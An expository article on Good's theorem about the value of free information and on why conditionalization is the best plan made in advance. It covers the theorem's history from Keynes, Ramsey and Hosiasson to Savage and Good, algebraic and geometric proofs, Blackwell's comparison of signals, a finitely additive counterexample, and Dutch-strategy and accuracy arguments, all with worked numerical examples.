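# Good's theorem on the value of information, and when updating on evidence is the best plan made in advance

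## What question does Good's theorem answer, and who answered it first?

Good's theorem is a result in decision theory, the mathematical study of choice under uncertainty. It concerns a person who must choose among several acts, does not know which will turn out best, and could learn something first at no cost. Suppose she chooses the act with the highest expected utility, which is the average value of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probability. According to the theorem, she never expects to lose by learning before she chooses, and she expects to gain if there is some chance that what she learns would give her reason to choose differently. The theorem is named after the British statistician I. J. Good, who published a short proof in 1967.

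A companion result concerns how to use the information. Before it arrives, the person can make a plan that pairs each thing she might learn with an act. Judged at that point, no plan is better than revising her probabilities by conditionalization, the standard rule, and then taking the act that the revised probabilities favour. This is a separate question from whether the information is worth getting. The two are easy to confuse because Good's proof assumes that the person will conditionalize and addresses only whether she should get the information.

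### Ayer's question

Good set out to resolve a difficulty that the philosopher A. J. Ayer raised in a 1957 paper on the logical conception of probability. On that conception, a probability is a relation between a hypothesis and a body of evidence, and its value depends only on what the two mean, not on anyone's opinions.

Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, describes Ayer's example of a bet on a horse named Eclipse. The probability that Eclipse wins has one value given only the fact that the champion jockey will ride Eclipse, and another given that fact and many others that bear on the race. Anyone would rather bet using the second value. Yet on the logical conception of probability both values are correct, each for its own evidence, and it is hard to see what makes one a better guide than the other. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap had already laid down a "principle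 of total evidence", the rule that one should calculate probabilities using all the evidence one has, and Ayer wanted to know what justified it.

Good gave a practical reason to prefer the better-informed probability. A person who acts on more evidence has at least as high an expected utility as she would have on less, so the reason applies to anyone who accepts expected utility as her standard. Good treated probabilities as a particular person's degrees of belief, so he did not rescue the logical conception on its own terms. He also did not show that the better-informed probability is the truer one.

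Good's theorem also didn't directly cover Carnap's principle, because the theorem is about gathering new evidence and the principle is about using evidence one already has. Good replied that a person's existing evidence is a kind of record, and that consulting it is itself an observation. If consulting it takes almost no effort, the theorem applies as it would to any experiment. This practical answer gives no reason to use evidence when no decision is at stake, which led Oddie (1997), in *Conditionalization, cogency, and cognitive value*, to look for a purely cognitive value in learning.

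### One decision, before and after a signal

Pettigrew (2024), in *The value of information and the epistemology of inquiry*, gives a small example that introduces the terms. An agent has two possible *acts*, staying indoors and going outside. The weather may be sunny, windy or rainy. These are the *states*, ways the world may be that, together with her act, fix the outcome. An outcome's *utility* is a number that measures how much she values it. Staying in has a utility of 8 whatever the weather. Going out has a utility of 14 in sun, 6 in wind and 1 in rain. Her *credences* are her degrees of belief, numbers between 0 and 1 that obey the laws of probability. She gives each kind of weather a credence of 1/3.

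The *expected utility* of an act is the sum, over the states, of its utility in each state times the credence in that state:

EU(a) = Σ P(s) × u(a, s), summing over states s.

This is (14 + 6 + 1)/3 = 7 for going out and 8 for staying in. If she must choose at once, she stays in.

Pettigrew then has the agent learn that it is sunny or windy. To include the other thing she might learn, suppose that a friend will tell her truthfully whether it is raining. Each possible report is a *signal*. The signals "dry" and "raining" form a *partition*, meaning that exactly one of them is true in every state and the agent learns which. *Conditionalization* is the rule that on learning e she replaces her credence P(s) with her old conditional credence P(s | e), which equals P(s and e)/P(e). On hearing "dry", she moves to 1/2 for sun, 1/2 for wind and 0 for rain. Going out now has an expected utility of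 (14 + 6)/2 = 10, so she goes out. On hearing "raining", she stays in.

A *policy*, or plan, is a rule that assigns an act to each possible signal. With two acts and two signals there are four.

| Policy | Sunny | Windy | Rainy | Expected utility before the signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in whatever the signal | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Go out whatever the signal | 14 | 6 | 1 | 7 |
| Go out if "dry", stay in if "raining" | 14 | 6 | 8 | 9⅓ |
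| Stay in if "dry", go out if "raining" | 8 | 8 | 1 | 5⅔ |

The last column shows each policy's *prior expected utility*, also called ex ante expected utility, which the agent computes with the credences she has before any signal arrives. The *value of information* is the prior expected utility of learning and then choosing, minus that of choosing immediately. Here it is 9⅓ − 8 = 1⅓, so she should be willing to give up any amount less than 1⅓ units of utility to hear her friend's answer.

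The result depends on when one makes the judgement. After "dry" the agent expects 10 from her choice. After "raining" she expects 8, which is no more than she expected before she asked. The value of the policy is the average of these two figures, weighted by her prior credences in the two signals: 2/3 × 10 + 1/3 × 8 = 9⅓.

Good's theorem generalizes the comparison between 9⅓ and 8. If the information is free and the signals form a partition, learning first has at least as high a prior expected utility as choosing at once. Its expected utility is strictly higher if the agent gives positive credence to some signal after which her original choice would no longer be among the best. The companion result generalizes the comparison down the last column. The best of the four policies is the one an agent carries out if she conditionalizes on the signal and then maximizes expected utility, and the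 same is true of every problem of this standard kind. Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, points out that Good's proof also assumes the agent is certain she will do both.

An *updating agent* conditionalizes on its signal and then takes the act with the highest expected utility by its new credences. An *updateless agent* picks the policy with the highest prior expected utility and follows it whatever it observes. The two behave identically in the cases of the weather and the truthful friend.

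The agent can still be unlucky. Suppose it is windy. Her friend truthfully reports that it is dry, so she reasons correctly, goes out, and gets 6. If she hadn't asked, she would have stayed in and got 8. The theorem can still hold because it is about her average result, calculated with the credences she has before she asks. On those credences, this loss of 2 is as likely as a gain of 6, which she gets if it is sunny. Pettigrew uses the example to argue that the theorem isn't obvious, since true information can improve the agent's position and still lead to a worse result.

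### Who proved what

The puzzle is older than Ayer. Torsell traces it to the Cambridge philosopher C. D. Broad, who discussed it for five pages in a 1914 book, and to John Maynard Keynes. In his 1921 *Treatise on Probability*, Keynes discussed whether, when two probabilities are equal, we should prefer to act on the one based on more knowledge. He found the question "highly perplexing" and did not pursue it further.

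Ramsey (1990), in *Weight or the Value of Knowledge*, took up the question in two manuscript pages that he wrote in the 1920s and never published. Frank Ramsey was a young colleague of Keynes at Cambridge who died in January 1930, and "weight" in his title alludes to Keynes's book. Torsell dates the rediscovery of the pages to 1986, when Skyrms visited the Ramsey archives at Cambridge, though the printed version places the manuscript at the University of Pittsburgh. Skyrms explains that in Ramsey's version the agent acts by setting some continuously adjustable quantities, and the payoff depends on whether an unknown proposition is true. Ramsey used the curvature of a graph to prove that finding out whether any second proposition is true has a positive expected gain, unless that proposition is irrelevant to the first. This conclusion is stronger than Good's because the quantities are adjustable,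 so every small change of credence shifts the best setting a little and any relevant news is of some use. If the agent has only a few acts to choose from, as with the weather, a signal may change her credences without changing what she should do, and is then worth nothing.

The first published argument is by Janina Hosiasson, a logician and philosopher from Warsaw. Hosiasson (1931), in *Why Do We Prefer Probabilities Relative to Many Data?*, began with a playing card just drawn from a full pack and lying face down. Given only this description, the probability that it is a jack, queen or king is 3/13. But the card has a mark on its back, and only one in five of the marked cards is a jack, queen or king, so given the mark as well, the probability is 1/5. Each probability is right for its description of the card, and Hosiasson asked why the second satisfies us more.

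Her answer compares two gamblers who face the same long series of bets, one of whom has a more detailed description of each trial. Torsell illustrates it with coins drawn from a bag. Red coins land heads with a chance of 0.8 and blue coins with a chance of 0.3. The average chance is 0.5, because 40 of every 100 coins are red. Each gambler calls heads or tails and wins or loses one unit on each toss. A gambler who cannot see the colours has no reason to prefer either call, and expects 0 from 100 tosses. A gambler who sees the colours calls heads on red and tails on blue. She expects 0.6 from each red coin and 0.4 from each blue one, for a total of 48 from 100 tosses.

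Hosiasson gave two arguments for the advantage. In the first, she assumed that events occur exactly as often as their probabilities indicate. The 40 red coins then give 32 heads, the 60 blue coins give 42 tails, and the informed gambler ends up 48 units ahead. This result concerns actual winnings, whereas Good's theorem concerns only expected ones, and it depends on the strong assumption about frequencies. Hosiasson thought that assumption too strong, and in her second argument she compared only the sums of expected gains, as Good would later do. She still assumed that the descriptions (here, the colours) turn up in their expected proportions. Torsell finds the role of this assumption puzzling and judges that Hosiasson's inequality does not need it.

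Hosiasson had spent the academic year 1929/30 in Cambridge, and a footnote in her paper acknowledges a debt to Ramsey's essay "Truth and Probability", which she read before it was in print. That essay treats probabilities as the degrees of belief that guide a person's choices, and is a different work from his note on the value of knowledge. In 1940 she published the first discussion of Carl Hempel's raven paradox, a well-known puzzle about confirmation. The Gestapo murdered her in Vilnius two years later.

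In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1972; first edition 1954), Savage set the result inside a full axiomatic theory of subjective probability and utility. He called the acts originally on offer "basic" and the policies built from them "derived". He remarked that an agent who may observe before choosing can always ignore what she observes, so her best derived act is worth at least as much as her best basic act. He also stated the companion result, that the best policy assigns to each possible observation the act with the highest expected utility given that observation.

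Savage's worked example is a shopper who may buy up to three pounds of grapes of uncertain quality. Without tasting them, her best choice is to buy one pound, which has an expected utility of 1. If she can first taste a few, with five possible impressions, she has 4⁵ = 1,024 policies to choose from. The best policy is to buy 0, 1, 1, 2 or 3 pounds as the impression improves. Its expected utility is about 1.26, so the taste is worth 0.26. A perfect test of quality would raise her expected utility to 2. In a later chapter, Savage proved the inequality formally for the kind of problem that statisticians usually treat, and worked out when an observation is worth nothing.

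Statisticians had the idea in several forms before Good wrote. Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer had treated the value of sampling information in their 1961 textbook, and Dennis Lindley had stated part of the proof in 1965. Good cited both, and Skyrms describes them as partial anticipations. In economics the usual reference is a 1951 paper by the statistician David Blackwell, who extended the result to comparing one experiment with another. According to a footnote in the proceedings that contain Ayer's paper, the astronomer Ernst Öpik claimed a mathematical proof, though Torsell could find no published trace of it. In 1967 Good added a compact proof for any finite list of acts and hypotheses, and the link to Ayer. He saw the link as perhaps the main value of his note, since "seventeen distinguished philosophers of science", Ayer and those who discussed his paper, had missed it.

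For decades, writers credited the theorem to one or more of Ramsey, Savage and Good. Graves (1989), in *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics*, called it the "Savage/Good result", and Oddie called it the "Ramsey-Good theorem". Torsell's paper credited Hosiasson too, and Pettigrew, who learned of her from Torsell, now attaches her name to the theorem. Pettigrew thinks the inequality was a lesser achievement than defining the value of gathering evidence by the utility of the act it would lead one to choose. Hosiasson was the first to publish that definition.

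Torsell and Pettigrew differ on how much she proved. Torsell regards Good's result as more general, because hers concerns one highly structured series of bets. Pettigrew credits her with a more general lemma, that a finer source of information is never worth less than a coarser one, with no information at all as the limiting case. They are judging generality by different standards. In Torsell's reconstruction, the less informed gambler has the same description for every trial, so to reach Pettigrew's lemma one must also apply her comparison separately within each of the coarser descriptions. This extra step is short, and she published first whether or not she is credited with it.

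## Why can free information never lower expected utility?

Good's proof gives an algebraic form to Savage's remark that an agent who observes before choosing can always ignore what she observes.

### The proof, line by line

Suppose there are finitely many acts, states and signals, and that looking changes neither the states nor the payoffs. The prior expected utility of choosing now is

max over a of Σ P(s) × u(a, s), summing over states s,

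where "max over a" means the largest value that any available act gives. If the agent looks first, she will face a similar maximum after each signal e, with P(s | e) in place of P(s). The prior expected utility of learning first is the average of those maxima, weighted by her credences in the signals:

Σ P(e) × [max over a of Σ P(s | e) × u(a, s)], with the outer sum over signals e.

Good's theorem is that the second quantity is at least as large as the first. The proof takes three steps.

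1. Exactly one signal will arrive, so P(s) is the sum of P(s and e) over all the signals. This lets us divide the expected utility of any act a into parts, one for each signal. Let f(e, a) = Σ P(s and e) × u(a, s), which is the part that comes from the cases where e arrives. The value of choosing now is then the max over a of Σ f(e, a), a maximum of sums.

2. P(e) is the same whichever act she takes, so we can move it inside the maximum. P(e) × P(s | e) equals P(s and e), so the value of learning first is Σ [max over a of f(e, a)], a sum of maxima.

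3. Let a\* be an act that is best now. For each signal, the largest f(e, a) is at least f(e, a\*), because a\* is one of the acts in the running. Adding up over the signals, the sum of maxima is at least Σ f(e, a\*), which is the value of choosing now.

The first step uses the law of conditional expectations, under which an act's expected utility now is the average of its expected utilities after each signal. SIPTA's *Conditional Probabilities and the value of information* (2022), a set of slides from a summer school on imprecise probability, derives the theorem from this law in a few lines.

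Ahmed and Salow explain the inequality in *Don't Look Now* with an analogy to tax policy. Suppose a government wants to maximize its citizens' total after-tax income. It can impose one tax regime on the whole United States, or give Alabama, Alaska and every other place the regime that is best for that place. The second scheme does at least as well in each place as any uniform regime. Since everyone lives in exactly one place, it also does at least as well overall. The places correspond to signals, and the tax regimes to acts.

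Pettigrew reaches the same conclusion from Savage's *sure-thing principle*. Savage imagined a businessman who would buy a property if he knew that the Democrat would win the next election, and also if he knew that the Republican would. He should therefore buy it without knowing who will win. Pettigrew applies this reasoning to the decision whether to look at a signal. Whatever the signal is, an agent who has conditionalized on it will think her new choice at least as good as the one she would have made without looking. So even before she knows the signal, she should be willing to look.

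### A worked example

Suppose there are two states, s1 with credence 0.4 and s2 with credence 0.6. Act A yields 10 in s1 and 0 in s2. Act B yields 0 in s1 and 6 in s2. Act C yields 4 in both. Before choosing, the agent can observe a signal, either e1 or e2. The signal e1 has probability 0.8 in s1 and 0.3 in s2.

Here the state doesn't determine which signal arrives, whereas the weather did determine what the truthful friend reported. The theorem still applies, because we could divide s1 into "s1 with e1" and "s1 with e2", and s2 likewise, and the signals would again form a partition of the states.

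The credence that s1 holds and e1 arrives is 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32, and the credence that s2 holds and e1 arrives is 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18. For e2, the credences are 0.08 with s1 and 0.42 with s2. Multiplying each credence by an act's payoff in that state gives the terms that add up to the act's expected utility.

| Act | Pays in s1 | Pays in s2 | Part from e1 | Part from e2 | Expected utility now |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
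| A | 10 | 0 | 3.20 | 0.80 | 4.00 |
| B | 0 | 6 | 1.08 | 2.52 | 3.60 |
| C | 4 | 4 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 4.00 |

An agent who chooses now has to pick a single row, so her highest expected utility is 4, from either A or C. An agent who sees the signal first can pick the best entry in each signal's column, which gives 3.20 + 2.52 = 5.72. The information is therefore worth 5.72 − 4 = 1.72.

We can get the same figure by updating her credences on each signal. The probability of e1 is 0.32 + 0.18 = 0.5, so the two signals are equally likely. After e1, her credence in s1 rises to 0.32/0.5 = 0.64, and A has an expected utility of 6.4, compared with 2.16 for B and 4 for C. After e2, it falls to 0.08/0.5 = 0.16, and B has an expected utility of 5.04, compared with 1.6 for A and 4 for C. Her expected utility before seeing the signal is the average of 6.4 and 5.04, which is 5.72.

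As with the weather, she can be unlucky. The signal has a 0.08 + 0.18 = 0.26 chance of leading her to an act that yields nothing, whereas C would have yielded 4 for certain. Looking is still better by her own standard, because the utilities already measure how much she values each outcome. A signal that always identified the state would raise her expected utility to 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 6 = 7.6, a gain of 3.6 over not looking. This unreliable signal provides a little under half of that gain.

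A signal can be useful even if it is usually wrong, provided that the agent knows this. Ahmed and Salow describe a bettor who can listen to a tipster before deciding whether to bet $1 at even odds on a horse called Red Rum. Suppose she thinks that Red Rum has a 30% chance of winning if the tipster forecasts a win and a 70% chance if he forecasts a loss, and that the two forecasts are equally likely. Without the tip, the bet is worth nothing to her. With it, she bets only when he forecasts a loss, and expects to make 40 cents each time she does. The tip is therefore worth 20 cents to her, the same as one from a tipster who is right 70% of the time.

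### When the gain is zero

The value of the information is the sum, over the signals e, of the gap between the largest f(e, a) and f(e, a\*). No gap can be negative, so the value is positive unless every gap is zero. This happens exactly when a single act is optimal after every signal to which the agent gives positive credence.

In the worked example, A and C are tied before she looks, and her total gain from looking is 1.72 whichever she would have chosen. If she would have chosen A, she gains nothing from e1, because she still chooses A after seeing it, and 2.52 − 0.80 = 1.72 from e2. If she would have chosen C, she gains 1.20 from e1 and 0.52 from e2.

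Torsell writes that the gain is positive unless the set of best acts is the same after every signal, which is slightly too strong when acts can tie. Suppose the agent has a credence of 0.38 in s1 and a signal will move it to 0.36 or 0.40. At 0.36, C is the only best act. At 0.40, A and C tie for best. The sets differ, but she can take C in both cases and would have taken it without the signal, so the signal is worth nothing.

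Irrelevant information is always worthless in this sense. Schurz (2025), in *The requirement of total evidence*, points out that irrelevant evidence doesn't change the probability of a hypothesis, so we can leave it out of the calculation. Relevant information can also be worthless, and the reason is easiest to see on a graph.

### The geometric proof

On a graph of expected utility against the agent's credence p in s1, each act is a straight line. A is worth 10p, B is worth 6 − 6p, and C is worth 4 whatever p is. V(p), the expected utility of the best act at p, is the height of the highest line. V follows B's line down from 6 until p = 1/3, runs flat along C's line until p = 0.4, and then follows A's line up to 10.

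For any list of acts, the function V is *convex*, which means that a straight line joining two points on its graph never passes below the graph. Suppose p is a weighted average of two credences q and r. Because the graph of an act's expected utility is straight, the act's expected utility at p is the same weighted average of its expected utilities at q and r. Those cannot exceed V(q) and V(r), so no act's expected utility at p can exceed the weighted average of V(q) and V(r).

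The other fact the proof needs is that the agent's current credence equals the average of the credences she might have after learning, weighted by how likely she thinks each is. In the example, 0.5 × 0.64 + 0.5 × 0.16 = 0.4. If she expected on average to become more confident in s1, she would already have reason to be more confident.

*Jensen's inequality* is the rule that, for a convex function, the average of its values is at least its value at the average. So the average of V after learning is at least V at the prior. In the example, V is 5.04 at 0.16 and 6.4 at 0.64. The straight line between these two points has a height of 5.72 at 0.4, where V is only 4. The value of the information is the vertical distance between the line and the graph at 0.4, which is 1.72.

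Skyrms uses this proof because it needs few assumptions. It relies on the convexity of V and on later credences averaging to the present one, but not on how the credences change, so it also covers some kinds of learning other than conditionalizing on a partition.

The graph also shows how relevant information can be worthless. Suppose the agent begins at 0.5, where A is best, and a signal will move her up or down by 0.05 with equal probability. Both 0.45 and 0.55 are on A's stretch of the graph, which is straight, so the line joining them lies along the graph and the gain is zero. A shift of 0.1 is also worth nothing, but a shift of 0.2 is worth 0.6 and a shift of 0.3 is worth 1.4. *Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information* (2024) traces this pattern to a 1984 paper by Roy Radner and Joseph Stiglitz, who noticed that information need not have diminishing returns. When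 there are finitely many acts worth considering, each is optimal over a range of credences, and someone well inside such a range gains nothing from a small amount of information. This matters when information has a small cost, because each observation in a series might not be worth its cost on its own, even though the whole series would be well worth having.

A and C tie at a credence of exactly 0.4, where the graph has a corner. If the agent starts at that credence, any signal that moves it at all has some value, because C is better just below 0.4 and A is better just above it.

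### Ramsey's diagram

Ramsey drew a graph of the same kind for his agent with adjustable quantities. It is a smooth curve with no straight stretches.

The proof of this is easiest to follow with a single quantity x. Suppose the agent's payoff is g(x) if some proposition H is true and h(x) if it is false. With credence p in H, she sets x so as to maximize p × g + (1 − p) × h. At the best setting the slope is zero and the curvature is negative:

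p × g′ + (1 − p) × h′ = 0, and p × g″ + (1 − p) × h″ < 0.

Let φ(p) be her expected utility at the best setting for p, and let x′ be the rate at which that setting changes as p changes. A tiny change in x makes no difference at a maximum, so φ′ = g − h, and differentiating again gives φ″ = (g′ − h′) × x′. Differentiating the slope condition gives g′ − h′ = −[p × g″ + (1 − p) × h″] × x′. Putting these together,

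φ″ = −[p × g″ + (1 − p) × h″] × (x′)².

The bracket is negative, so φ″ is positive and the curve bends upwards wherever the best setting moves with p.

Ramsey then supposed that the agent could find out whether another proposition K is true, where K matters to her only because it bears on H. He marked three of her credences in H on the horizontal axis: p is her present credence, r is her credence given K, and s is her credence given that K is false (s is a number here, not a state). Since p is a weighted average of r and s, it lies between them. Skyrms explains that a straight line joins the points on the curve above r and s, and a vertical segment PQ runs from the curve to that line at p. The length of PQ is the expected gain from finding out whether K is true. It is positive unless r and s both equal p, in which case K is irrelevant to H.

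For example, suppose she loses (1 − x)² if H is true and x² if it is false, as in some schemes for scoring forecasts. Her best setting is x = p, and φ(p) = −p(1 − p). If a signal will move her credence up or down by d with equal probability, her expected gain is d². A shift of 0.05 from 0.5 was worth nothing to the agent who chose among A, B and C, but it is worth 0.0025 to this one. Halving the shift divides the gain by four, so small amounts of information still have small value for her.

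### Comparing one signal with another

The comparison so far has been between a signal and no signal. David Blackwell's theorem extends it to any two signals. The first is at least as valuable as the second in every decision problem, whatever the acts and utilities, exactly when the second can be produced by adding noise to the first.

Adding noise means replacing the signal e with a new signal e′, chosen at random with probabilities that may depend on e but not on the state. Suppose the agent in the worked example learns whether e1 or e2 occurred from an assistant who is wrong a quarter of the time. The report "e1" now has a probability of 0.65 in s1 and 0.4 in s2. Her credence in s1 moves to 0.52 after "e1" and 0.28 after "e2", instead of 0.64 and 0.16. She still chooses A after "e1" and B after "e2", but her expected utility is only 4.76. The assistant's mistakes reduce the value of the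 signal from 1.72 to 0.76.

The easy half of the theorem is that adding noise to a signal never helps. An agent who sees the original signal could add the noise herself, with dice if necessary, and act on the result. She would then take the same acts with the same probabilities in every state as someone who sees only the noisy version, so her expected utility would be the same. Her best policy must be at least as good as this one. Hosiasson's comparison of a finer source of information with a coarser one is a special case, because merging several signals into one is a simple way to lose information. Good's theorem is the extreme case, in which the noise removes all the information.

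The harder half is that if a second signal cannot be produced from the first by adding noise, then the second is worth more in some decision problem. The proof represents each signal as a point in space whose coordinates are the probabilities of each report in each state. The points for signals that can be produced from the first by adding noise form a closed, convex set. The second signal's point lies outside this set, so a flat surface separates the two. The position of that surface gives the payoffs of a decision problem with one act for each report of the second signal. In this problem, following the second signal beats every policy based on the first.

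Many pairs of signals cannot be ranked in this way, because which one is more valuable depends on what the agent has to decide. Suppose the alternative to the original signal is a test that gives a positive result half the time in s1 and never in s2. A positive result proves s1, and a negative one lowers her credence in s1 from 0.4 to 0.25. With acts A, B and C, the test gives her an expected utility of 5.6, compared with 5.72 from the original signal. Now suppose she must decide whether to do something that gains her 1 in s1 and loses her 10 in s2. The original signal is worth nothing here, because it never makes her confident enough to go ahead. The test is worth 0.2, because a positive result has a probability of 0.2 and makes it safe to proceed.

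### An exception with infinitely many signals

The first step of Good's proof sums over finitely many signals. With infinitely many, the step requires the agent's credences to be *countably additive*, meaning that her credence that one of infinitely many mutually exclusive events in a list will occur equals the sum of her credences in each. Merely *finitely additive* credences must meet this condition only for finite lists. Someone with such credences can treat all the positive integers as equally likely, giving each a credence of 0 while being certain that one of them will come up. Savage's axioms permit credences like these, so the exception arises within the theory in which he proved the result.

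Joseph Kadane, Mark Schervish and Teddy Seidenfeld showed that free information can have negative value for such an agent. For example, suppose someone flips a fair coin out of the agent's sight and uses the result to decide how to pick a positive integer n. If the coin landed heads, n is 1 with probability 1/2, 2 with probability 1/4, 3 with probability 1/8, and so on. If it landed tails, all the integers are equally likely, so each has probability 0. The agent may learn n before deciding whether to take a bet that pays 1 on heads and loses 2 on tails.

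If she decides now, she declines the bet, since its expected utility is −1/2. If she first learns that n is 7, she becomes certain of heads and takes the bet, because her prior credence was 1/256 that the coin landed heads and n is 7, and 0 that it landed tails and n is 7. The same would happen with any other number. She can foresee this, so from her present point of view learning n amounts to taking a bet worth −1/2, and she should be willing to give up as much as half a unit of utility to avoid learning it.

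The first step of the proof fails because her credence in tails is 1/2, but her credences in "tails and n is 1", "tails and n is 2" and so on add up to 0. The geometric proof fails for the same reason. Her credence in heads is 1/2 now but will certainly be 1 after she learns n, so her possible later credences do not average to her current one. Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld describe this as a failure of *conglomerability*, the property that a credence always lies within the range of values it could take once the agent learns which member of a partition is true.

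She loses half a unit by learning n and then conditionalizing on it, so she could avoid the loss by learning n and declining the bet anyway. She could also ask to be told n only if it is 10 or less, and otherwise just that it is more than 10. There are then eleven possible signals, and Good's proof applies. If she hears a number, she is certain of heads and takes the bet. If she hears "more than 10", her credence in heads falls to about 0.001 and she declines. This coarser information is worth almost +1/2 to her, compared with −1/2 for the exact value of n.

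## Why is conditionalizing the best plan for using the information?

Conditionalizing was a bad plan for the agent who learned the exact value of n. But when there are finitely many possible signals and they form a partition, no plan is better, judged by the agent's credences before the signal arrives, than conditionalizing on the signal and then taking the act with the highest expected utility. This is the companion result to Good's theorem.

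### Dividing a policy into parts

Let π be a policy, so that π(e) is the act it assigns to signal e, and let e(s) be the signal that arrives in state s. The states must be detailed enough to settle which signal arrives, so in the worked example "s1 with e1" and "s1 with e2" count as two states. The policy's prior expected utility is

EU(π) = Σ P(s) × u(π(e(s)), s), summing over states s.

Exactly one signal arrives in each state, so we can group the states by signal and add up each group separately. In every state in the group for e, the agent takes the same act, π(e). The group's total is therefore f(e, π(e)), where f(e, a) is, as in Good's proof, the part of act a's expected utility that comes from the cases where e arrives. Adding up the groups gives

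EU(π) = Σ f(e, π(e)), summing over signals e.

A policy's prior expected utility is a sum of terms, one for each signal, and each term depends only on the act chosen at that signal. This property is called *separability*. Changing the act planned for e1 leaves the other terms the same, so the agent can find the best policy by choosing, for each signal separately, the act that maximizes its term.

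An updating agent would take exactly these acts. The term f(e, a) is P(e) times the expected utility of a after conditionalizing on e. Since P(e) is the same for every act, the act with the largest term also has the highest expected utility by the updated credences. Updateless and updating agents therefore behave alike whenever separability holds, except that they may break ties differently. The argument applies only when P(e) is positive. If the agent gives a signal zero credence, its term is 0 whatever she plans, so the result doesn't constrain her plan for that signal.

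The example with acts A, B and C and signals e1 and e2 has nine policies. The table shows the prior expected utility of each.

| | A after e2 | B after e2 | C after e2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A after e1 | 4.00 | 5.72 | 5.20 |
| B after e1 | 1.88 | 3.60 | 3.08 |
| C after e1 | 2.80 | 4.52 | 4.00 |

The best policy is A after e1 and B after e2, which is what the agent does if she conditionalizes and maximizes. Because of separability, the gap between any two rows is the same in every column. For example, A after e1 is 1.20 better than C after e1 whatever she does after e2. She can therefore decide what to do after e1 without deciding what to do after e2. This also saves work, since Savage's shopper has 1,024 policies for buying grapes but can find the best by comparing four quantities at each of five impressions, which takes only 20 figures.

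Suppose instead that someone deducted 2 from the agent's payoff whenever her policy assigned different acts to the two signals. Taking A after e1 and B after e2 would then be worth only 3.72, and the best policies would be always taking A and always taking C, each worth 4. The agent could no longer choose an act for e1 without considering her plan for e2, because A would be best after e1 if she planned A or B for e2, but C would be best if she planned C.

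### Why other ways of updating do worse

An agent can choose the right acts without having the right credences. Suppose that after e1 she moves to a credence of 0.5 in s1 instead of 0.64. A now has an expected utility of 5, compared with 3 for B and 4 for C, so she still takes A. If she conditionalizes on e2, she carries out the best policy, and her prior expected utility is 5.72, the same as a conditionalizer's. Any credence in s1 above 0.4 after e1 and below 1/3 after e2 would lead to the same acts, so conditionalizing isn't the only best plan for this decision problem.

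Our agent and a conditionalizer choose differently in another decision. Suppose that, after the signal, each may buy a bet that costs 0.57 and pays 1 if s1 is true. After e1, the conditionalizer's credence in s1 is 0.64, so she expects to gain 0.64 − 0.57 = 0.07 and buys the bet. Our agent's credence is 0.5, so she expects to lose 0.07 and declines. After e2, both decline. Since e1 has a probability of 0.5, our agent's prior expected utility is 0.5 × 0.07 = 0.035 lower than the conditionalizer's.

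Any rival rule does worse than conditionalizing in some decision problem. Suppose an agent gives positive credence to a signal e, and her prior credence in some proposition conditional on e is q, but her rule moves her to a different credence r when she receives e. If she is then offered a bet that pays 1 if the proposition is true, at a price halfway between q and r, she will make the wrong choice by the standard of her prior credences. Her expected loss, compared with conditionalizing, is P(e) × |q − r| / 2. She cannot make up this loss after other signals, because a conditionalizer does at least as well after those. Conditionalization is therefore the only rule that is optimal in every decision problem, setting aside signals with zero credence.

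Peter Brown published the general argument in *Conditionalization and Expected Utility* (1976). The blog post *Accuracy-based argument for Conditionalization* (2013) explains the theorem he proved there.

The agent knows that she will learn which member of a partition is true and then face a choice. She chooses a rule in advance for revising her credences, knowing that she will maximize expected utility relative to the credences it gives her. The utility of a rule in a state is the utility, in that state, of the act it leads her to take. Brown's theorem is that she expects to do at least as well by conditionalizing as by following any other rule, and that for some sets of acts she expects to do better.

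The proof again takes one signal at a time and compares the conditionalizer's act with the act the rival rule leads to. Good's inequality is the special case where the rival rule is to keep one's prior credences whatever the signal, because someone who follows that rule takes the same act she would have taken without looking.

According to *Accuracy-based argument for Conditionalization*, the conditionalizer does strictly better whenever her act is the only best one after some signal. This also requires that the signal have positive credence and that the rival rule lead to a different act. In the original problem, for example, A is the only best act after e1, but the agent with a credence of 0.5 loses nothing because she also takes A.

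A related argument, which Pettigrew (2019) calls the Dutch Strategy Argument in *What is conditionalization, and why should we do it?*, concerns certain losses rather than the expected losses in Brown's argument. Suppose that before the signal arrives, our agent pays 0.62 for a bet that pays 1 if s1 is true, but is cancelled and refunded if e2 arrives. The bet looks favourable to her because her conditional credence in s1 given e1 is 0.64. She also accepts a side bet that wins 0.05 if e1 arrives and loses 0.04 if e2 does. If e1 arrives, her credence in s1 becomes 0.5, so she sells the main bet for 0.52. She loses 0.10 on that bet and wins 0.05 on the side bet, for a net loss of 0.05. If e2 arrives, she loses 0.04. She therefore loses money either way, although each transaction looked good to her when she made it.

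Pettigrew states the general theorem that if a rule specifies a single response to each signal and differs from conditionalization, then some pair of decisions, one before the signal and one after, will lead an agent who follows the rule to a guaranteed loss of this kind. An agent who conditionalizes is never vulnerable to such a loss.

Economists tend to express the converse in terms of *dynamic consistency*, which means that later preferences agree with the plan that was best at the start. Hanany and Klibanoff (2007), in *Updating preferences with multiple priors*, call dynamic consistency the primary justification for Bayesian updating. If an expected-utility maximizer's later preferences always agree with her plan, her new credences must be her old conditional credences. They could not find a published statement of precisely this result, so they proved it themselves.

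### The parallel result for accuracy

An agent who doesn't know which decision she will face may want credences that serve her well across many. Suppose someone will pick the price of the bet on s1 at random between 0 and 1. After e1, the agent with a credence of 0.5 chooses wrongly only if the price is between 0.5 and 0.64. Averaged over all prices, her expected loss after e1 is 0.14² / 2 = 0.0098, which is half the square of the difference between her credence and the conditional credence of 0.64.

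The same square appears if we ignore decisions and measure how accurate her credences are. The *Brier score*, a standard measure of inaccuracy, penalizes a credence of x in a proposition by (1 − x)² if the proposition is true and x² if it is false. A conditionalizer's expected inaccuracy about s1 is 0.2304 after e1 and 0.1344 after e2, for an average of 0.1824. The agent who moves to 0.5 after e1 has an expected inaccuracy of 0.25 there, which is 0.14² higher, and an average of 0.1922. If neither had looked, both would have had an expected inaccuracy of 0.24.

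In *Justifying conditionalisation* (2006), the philosophers Hilary Greaves and David Wallace turned this into a general argument. They replaced the utility of acts with *epistemic utility*, which measures how good it is, purely as a matter of knowing about the world, to have certain credences when the world is in a certain state. They proved that, under certain conditions, conditionalization is the only updating rule that maximizes expected epistemic utility.

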